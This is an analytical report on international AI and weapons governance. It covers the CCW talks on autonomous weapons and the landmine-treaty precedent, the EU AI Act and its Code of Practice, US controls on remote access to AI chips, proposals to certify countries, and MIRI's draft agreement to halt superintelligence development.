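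Critics think the negotiators conceded too much. Civil society groups argued during the talks that most of the risks come from AI that private companies design and use, and that exempting those companies would leave a largely symbolic law. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the provision on companies a "get-out clause" and doubts that talks at the United Nations, where states are far less like-minded, will produce a binding treaty. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, answered that rules on AI had to be binding but flexible enough for each country to fit them into its own law. The Commission could add that the convention does not weaken the AI Act, which already binds companies in the EU.

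That defence works better for people in the EU than for people elsewhere, who have no AI Act to protect them. The EU gave up automatic coverage of companies largely to win over the United States, and has so far received a US signature that will probably not lead to ratification. A stricter text might have had fewer supporters. The parties could still add stronger duties through protocols or amendments, as the parties to the ozone convention did after 1985, but their conference cannot meet until the convention is in force. The EU will probably have the most influence there at first. Hoxtell expects the EU to face the same choice again when the parties decide how much members must disclose about their compliance, because demanding rules could deter the states that have yet to ratify.

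## Autonomous weapons talks and the landmine treaty

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Campaigners now want the supporters of a treaty to negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and its partners did with landmines in 1996. States signed the landmine treaty fourteen months after Canada proposed it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

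The CCW dates from 1980 and took effect in December 1983. Its separate protocols regulate particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like it to be another protocol.

### From discussion to draft

In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the subject to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator. That year the CCW's parties asked for informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met three times between 2014 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group, which affirm that the law of armed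 conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use, but add no new duties.

In December 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus and without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). The experts could therefore draft the contents of a treaty but not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty.

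The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to its preface, no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did, so any state could still reopen any sentence.

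The last session began on 31 August 2026 with 30 hours of meeting time left. In OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a South Korean campaigner who attended describes a dispute over whether the text should refer to "the specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". Under the first wording, "people in khaki carrying long objects" might count as a group, and the machine could choose among everyone who matched. Pakistan warned that such a system would then fall outside the definition. The second wording would require a person to identify each target in advance. Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted the second wording, but the final text uses the first.

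The other dispute was about the phrase "human judgement and control". The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control" to come first. Egypt objected that a technical safeguard on the machine might then count as compliance without anyone exercising judgement. The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence requiring people to exercise judgement whatever form control takes.

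The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC complained that a proposal to ban unpredictable weapons had disappeared despite overwhelming support.

### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty have used it to show how many states agree with them, though its resolutions do not bind states.

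| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The resolutions became more demanding. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the second set up consultations in New York. The resolution of October 2026 called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

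A government's vote in New York is a poor guide to what it will accept in Geneva. OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*, another column by a campaigner, points out that South Korea voted for the 2025 resolution but supported a non-binding document at the review conference.

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The Los Angeles Times describes this as a deadline for opening negotiations, but his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, confirmed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that Guterres had wanted the treaty finished by then. States neither opened negotiations nor concluded a treaty by the deadline.

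### The review conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. Before the one in November 2026, they had three timetables to choose from. The seven sponsors of negotiations, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian chair of the relevant committee, suggested a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States wanted the experts to meet for ten days a year and produce a non-binding document by 2031.

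The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. It objected to letting observers speak, particularly the European Union, which it accused of using its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, eventually let observers speak after all the parties had finished, without a live broadcast. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one.

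Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the proposed mandate through the final two days.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
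| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappears |

The parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Nakamitsu said a binding treaty was still possible, since the expert group may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Unlike the 2023 mandate, the new one does commit the group to produce an instrument. But the parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, and they must decide by consensus again before anything becomes law.

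Reports disagree about whether France and Germany support a binding law. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) puts them among at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, lists both among the opponents. Both had signed up to a paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for a group of states ready to start negotiations. France was also trying to win support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which could explain why reporters counted France on both sides.

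### How consensus weakened the mandate

Consensus in the CCW does not require every party to like a text, only that none of them objects to it.

The bargaining model used for the Trans-Pacific Partnership shows that states wanting weak limits benefit when every state must agree. On its scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban), a state that wants 1 will reject anything above 2, because that would be further from its goal than the 0 that results if the talks collapse. Even if a hundred other states want 8, they can get 2 at most.

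Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 parties to the CCW could have opened negotiations without Russia or the United States. The 98 states in favour may have included some non-parties, but probably not many. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties.

The majority accepted the weak text because the expert group's mandate was running out. If the conference had failed to renew it, the talks under the CCW would have stopped. Governments with a second forum ready could have refused the last few concessions, since they would have lost less if the talks collapsed.

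A majority of the parties to the CCW could probably force negotiations on a new protocol to open, but could not force a text through. Under Article 8, a majority, currently 65, can have a conference called to negotiate a protocol. The 66 parties that were ready in August would have been just enough. But the same article requires the conference to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the convention itself, by consensus.

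### Early opposition and weapons in use

In its paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued against a treaty, saying that nobody had established a need for new prohibitions and that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians. It also warned that a treaty binding only some states would fragment the law. The OhmyNews columnist calls these arguments sophistry, but fragmentation is a real drawback of leaving the CCW. The United States told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, yet it hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

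Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. In November its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept.

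Russia and the United States took their positions before any autonomous weapon was widely reported to have attacked people, so existing use does not explain those positions. In 2017 Russia argued that discussion was premature because no working examples existed. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed it. The United States was already making its argument about protecting civilians. The first widely reported attack, which is still disputed, took place in Libya in 2020.

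It is still hard to say how widely armies use these weapons, because they rarely disclose whether a person approved a particular strike. The ICRC called the weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That could be true even if, as WGCU reported, people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza.

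Russia has become more obstructive because of the war in Ukraine, raising procedural objections every year since 2022. The United States changed its vote in 2025, after President Trump returned to office, so the change of government explains the shift better than events on the battlefield do. Meanwhile, more states became ready to negotiate, and Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, supported a new protocol or was willing to consider one, according to Antena 3. Experience with the weapons has therefore not led every government to oppose a protocol.

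Starting earlier would probably not have been enough. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely, but major militaries expected little from those weapons. They expect much more from autonomous weapons, as some states did from seabed minerals in 1982.

### How landmines left Geneva

In May 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines without banning them. Canada invited 50 governments that wanted stricter rules to a meeting in Ottawa in October. On its last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban.

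Austria wrote the first draft of the landmine treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines without exceptions. Governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and completed it in Oslo in September 1997. Full participants in Oslo had to endorse a declaration in favour of a total ban, and they could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, permission to keep the mines that protected its anti-tank mines, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

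The treaty opened for signature on 3 December 1997, and 122 states signed within two days. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications. Parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The treaty allows no reservations.

Austria kept far more of its first text than the first drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention did. The choice of participants helped, because nearly everyone in Oslo had accepted the aim before arriving. The voting rule stopped the remaining objectors from weakening the text.

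Supporters of other weapons treaties later used the same approach, with some changes.

| Subject | Where consensus failed | Where states finished the treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Main outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | CCW, 1996 | Conference in Oslo | December 1997 | March 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions | CCW, 2006 | Conference in Dublin | December 2008 | August 2010 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
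| Arms trade | UN conference, 2013 | General Assembly | June 2013 | December 2014 | United States (signed, not ratified), Russia, India |

Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty when its text was almost finished and most major governments had already shaped it. Its supporters took it to a General Assembly vote days later. A vote there in 2028 could rescue a blocked autonomous weapons treaty in the same way, but only if the experts in Geneva have written a strong text by then.

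### What the outsiders did with their mines

The major powers stayed out of the landmine treaty because they still wanted mines. The United States planned to use them to defend South Korea, while Russia, China, India and Pakistan have long land borders. Some of these states still changed their conduct. According to WGCU, the United States stopped deploying mines over time and reduced its stockpile. China destroyed most of its old stock, and open trade in anti-personnel mines between states almost ended.

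The treaty was only partly responsible for this restraint. The United States last used large numbers of mines in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, before Canada proposed a treaty. Because no treaty bound the United States, its restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump lifted limits on the use of mines in January 2020. President Biden restored the limits in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved sending mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty and so is not allowed to accept them. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

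Russia's invasion also weakened support among the treaty's members. In 2025 five parties that border Russia gave notice that they would leave, arguing that they could not give up a weapon that Russia would use against them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, reducing the number of parties from 166 to 161. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

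Withdrawal from the landmine treaty takes six months, and a state at war when that period ends must remain a party until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected.

### A treaty without the main producers

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would be quicker to write than a CCW protocol, and its supporters could restore the bans dropped in September. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges governments to "take the issue elsewhere", to a body where the majority can decide. Austria, which drafted the landmine text, is one of the seven states that proposed negotiations this time. The 98 states in favour are a better estimate of the likely membership than the 163 that voted for the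 resolution in New York, though some of the 98 would probably stay out.

The treaty could still influence outsiders through investment and trade. After the cluster munitions treaty, many banks and pension funds in member states stopped investing in companies that made the weapons. The United States never joined, but Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. An autonomous weapons treaty could discourage companies in the same way, especially those that sell to European armies, but it would have much less effect on a Russian manufacturer selling to its own government.

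Public disapproval would also be harder to mobilise against autonomous weapons. A mine left in a field shows that someone broke the ban, and investigators can often tell where it was made. The wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person approved the attack, and an army could add autonomous targeting to a remotely controlled drone with a software update. Those outside the treaty could therefore deny using the banned weapons, and parties might suspect one another of cheating.

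The departures from the landmine treaty point to a more serious weakness. Countries such as Cambodia and Mozambique gained from the landmine ban whatever Russia did, because the mines that injured their people were on their own land. A state that fears attack by an army with autonomous weapons is less certain to gain from a ban on them, because it would give up a defence while the attacker kept its weapons. Poland and the Baltic states would probably stay out of a complete ban, or leave it in a crisis. They would have to give up less under the narrower approach the ICRC recommends, which would ban weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and regulate the rest.

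Such a treaty would be worth having because it would set standards and influence companies, but it would not remove the weapons from the wars where they matter most. This kind of treaty is even less suitable for frontier AI, because one developer outside it might cause a disaster that affects every member.

Supporters could also start drafting outside the CCW without leaving it. If they had a text and a host country ready by 2028, a Russian objection would no longer end the negotiations. The United States would then have to choose between helping to write the rules in Geneva and letting others write them elsewhere. In 1997 the United States tried to influence the landmine treaty only in the final weeks, after the other governments had settled most of the text.

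## The EU AI Act and US chip controls: reaching firms without a treaty

A government can bind a foreign company without the home state's consent if the company needs something the government controls. The European Union controls access to a market of about 450 million people, and its AI Act applies to any firm that sells AI there. The United States controls the supply of the best AI chips, which American companies design. Since 19 November 2026 it has used that control to limit how much computing power data centres in other countries can rent to Chinese firms.

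### Whom the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Under Article 2, it covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. A firm in Chicago that ranks job applicants for an employer in Madrid could fall under the Act even without an office in Europe.

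Article 2 of the AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An American developer could train a model of any size and keep it for its own engineers in California without having any obligations under the Act. Once it sold access in the EU, it would have to document how it had trained the model.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

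The Act sets stricter duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. These providers must notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. An investigation would usually start with a request for information, in which the Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies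 to a firm that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

### What a firm gains by signing the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's list of signatories that August included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

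Suppose two American firms each have an annual turnover of €50 billion and sell a model in the EU that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. One has signed the whole Code and the other none of it.

| | Firm that signed | Firm that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All those on models with systemic risk | The same |
| Proof of compliance | It can show that it follows the Code | It must justify its own methods, and the Commission expects a comparison with the Code |
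| Requests for information | Probably fewer | Probably more |
| Maximum fine | €1.5 billion, but the Commission must take its commitments into account | €1.5 billion |

Signing the Code makes dealings with the regulator easier but does not give a firm immunity. Refusing also has advantages, because the firm avoids detailed promises such as the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A firm in xAI's position has to find its own way to prove that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

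No such law backs the accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties or fines. If Meta dropped its external auditor, the government might use consumer law to accuse it of deceiving the public, but it could not enforce the accord itself.

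Meta and xAI signed the accord after rejecting all or part of the European Code. This is weak evidence of the accord's value, because the firms gave up little by signing. Meta would face the same EU fine for breaking the AI Act whether it had signed the Code, the accord or neither.

### Do firms follow EU rules worldwide?

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. A company may follow EU rules everywhere because making one global product is cheaper than making two. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply. Bradford gave five conditions for the effect, and AI meets some of them better than others.

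| Condition | How far AI meets it |
|---|---|
| A large market | Met for most American developers, less so for Chinese firms that sell mainly at home |
| A capable regulator | The Commission has legal powers but little experience of testing frontier models |
| Strict rules | Stricter than US federal law, though vague in places |
| A target that cannot move away | Partly met: customers stay in Europe, but developers can train elsewhere |
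| A product that is costly to divide | Met for training, but not for features and release dates |

The last condition, that making a separate version for Europe is impractical, matters most. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would train a separate one for Europe. If EU law leads a developer to remove pirated books from its training data or to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, users in India get the same model. But the developer can easily limit other changes to Europe, such as switching off a feature, adding a warning or delaying the release.

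Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that parts of the Act would spread through both companies and foreign laws. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply the rules outside the EU. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is some evidence of the spread through foreign laws. Like the Act, it puts extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas and applies to foreign firms.

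Meta, by contrast, withheld its new Llama models that could process images from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and its later licences for such models excluded companies based there. Its main worry was probably data protection law, but the case shows that a large firm can withhold a product from the EU and still release it elsewhere. American law has not simply followed the EU's either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the 10^26 FLOP threshold from President Biden's executive order, not the EU's 10^25.

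It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the EU had finished its law, and the Code built on that practice. An American developer that follows the Code's safety chapter worldwide may have done the same without it. But the EU makes such practices harder to abandon, at least for models that a firm sells in Europe.

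The EU has also had to delay some of its rules. Duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several member states had been slow to appoint regulators. Companies and the US government had also pressed for looser rules.

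By legislating first, the EU therefore gave others a text to study before it could show them that the text worked. The delay weakens the Brussels effect, because a company has little reason to redesign a product worldwide for rules that may change again. But the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. The EU also changed its law within about eight months of the Commission's proposal, whereas each party would have had to ratify an amendment to a treaty.

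### The American chip rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting the chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as operators built data centres there to supply computing power to China.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this on 16 November 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two main licence requirements.

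| Licence requirement | What it covers | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| By use, worldwide | Chips for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| By destination | Advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the required reports are made |

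The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence. The earlier rules required licences for about 40 countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates alongside the five new destinations, although the department's summary omits it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, which probably accounts for the difference.

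"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s could perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year, about the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group. A Chinese firm might avoid it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected centres, but could not easily combine their chips for one large training run.

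The rule still applies after the first sale. A data centre in Johor that buys chips for local customers needs American permission if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf. Suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers. The law firm says suppliers are presumed to know of a forbidden use if the centre will not provide that information.

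BIS also put pressure on governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to buy chips. The Montreal Protocol's parties threatened trade restrictions against states outside a treaty they had negotiated together, whereas the US alone wrote the chip rule, decides who has broken it and chooses the penalty. The exemption for American-owned companies also gives them an advantage over local and European data centre operators in the five countries.

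American lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to control rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had long advised companies that export law did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers over remote access. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. If a court disagreed, it could strike down the control on rented computing power and leave the ordinary limits on shipping chips in place.

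### Compliance, evasion and Chinese chips

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction here means applying one country's law to dealings between companies in other countries. Two days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against what the presidents had agreed.

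The EU also applies its law to foreign companies, but the connection to its own territory is more obvious, because the AI Act protects people in Europe from products that firms choose to sell there. The American rule can apply to a Malaysian company serving a Chinese customer, because the chips depend on American technology.

Malaysia nevertheless accepted the rule. "We will comply," said its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimated that the rule could reduce the country's growth in 2027 by up to 0.19 percentage points. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities. Malaysia told data centre operators not to serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*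 (2026).

A government may be willing to comply but lack the means to check compliance. Malaysia's trade minister said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that the ministry had no details from data centre operators about their Chinese customers. Operators had not been required to disclose them, and some provide only the building and may not know who uses the chips. Malaysia plans to require disclosure by law but does not expect to introduce its data centre bill until 2027.

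Smuggling is another way around the controls. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It extrapolated from known cases, so the range is more informative than the median. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names smuggling and remote access as the main reasons its estimate of China's computing power could be far off. The new rule may reduce rentals while making smuggling more profitable, but nobody has good enough figures on either to measure the net effect.

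Chinese companies can also buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent in a year. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties partly to Beijing, which promotes local chips and makes companies seek approval to import Nvidia's, so American controls explain only part of the decline.

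The November rule seems to have pushed this further. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), a blog post based on a Reuters report, says that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia products in 2027 and might move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar plans. But Chinese factories cannot expand fast enough to replace everything. Tencent expected its total spending to fall, and its president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

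Market shares also exaggerate how far China has caught up, because Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work after Chinese suppliers had taken more than half the Chinese market. The Hudson Institute, which favours strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If that is roughly right, the controls will hold China back for several years. They also give Chinese firms a strong reason to build a supply chain that Washington cannot cut off, so the United States would have more to offer in a treaty negotiation now than later.

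### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to use market access and chip supply together under common rules. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for overseeing AI. It would audit governments rather than individual companies, and certify governments whose laws and regulators met the standards. Members would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Certification might require a government to adopt both restrictions.

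Aviation works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well states supervise their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately checks whether foreign regulators meet those standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe each airline was. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The restriction gave the airlines a reason to press their government for better supervision.

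Under certification, Malaysia would be held to a published standard and an audit instead of the US government's judgement, and it would have a say in revising the rules. The United States would gain foreign regulators required to collect the customer records that Malaysia lacks, but it would have to accept an audit of its own oversight and give up some freedom to choose its targets. A White House that prefers voluntary promises from US companies would probably refuse.

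The proposal also depends on states agreeing on what safe oversight of AI requires. Aviation regulators had decades of accident investigations to learn from before anyone audited them, but AI regulators have no comparable record. The EU's delay over high-risk systems shows how long even friendly governments can take to write technical standards.

Import bans could cover chips and online AI services. As with goods made using CFCs, though, the bans would be hard to apply to products that were only made with the help of AI, so much of an uncertified country's trade would be unaffected.

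Large countries might escape the penalties. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, has never listed the United States or China, although its own reviews found serious gaps in both. An AI organisation might be similarly reluctant to refuse either country certification, because its members would depend so much on trade with both. China could also offer its own chips and models to other uncertified countries and form a rival market.

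A good national regulator can still miss a dangerous product. The US aviation regulator was one of the most respected in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft then crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Governments responded by grounding the 737 MAX, but they could not withdraw an AI model whose weights had been released. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a certified government could still train a dangerous model in a military programme.

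## The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The fullest published draft of a treaty against superintelligence is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit research group, released in November 2025. No government has adopted it. Its fifteen articles would halt the training of larger AI models, and much of the research behind them, possibly for decades. The United States and China would run the agreement together. No article requires particular countries, or a minimum number of them, to join before the agreement takes effect, but its procedures could not work without both the United States and China.

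MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, defends such a drastic treaty by arguing that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The drafters think a much lower chance of catastrophe would still justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task.

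### Two governments in charge

Article I forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines it as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so the drafters added a presumption that any AI development breaking the training limits without permission is an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a company only wanted a better translation model.

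An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, fund the agreement and appoint the head of a technical body. The technical body would write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could admit other countries later, and the drafters leave open which ones.

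Parties outside the Council can recommend amendments, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it. Under the Montreal Protocol, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. By joining MIRI's agreement, Brazil or Germany would accept in advance whatever the United States and China later decided. The drafters argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and lets the rules change quickly. It would also give middle powers a good reason to refuse to join without a seat on the Council.

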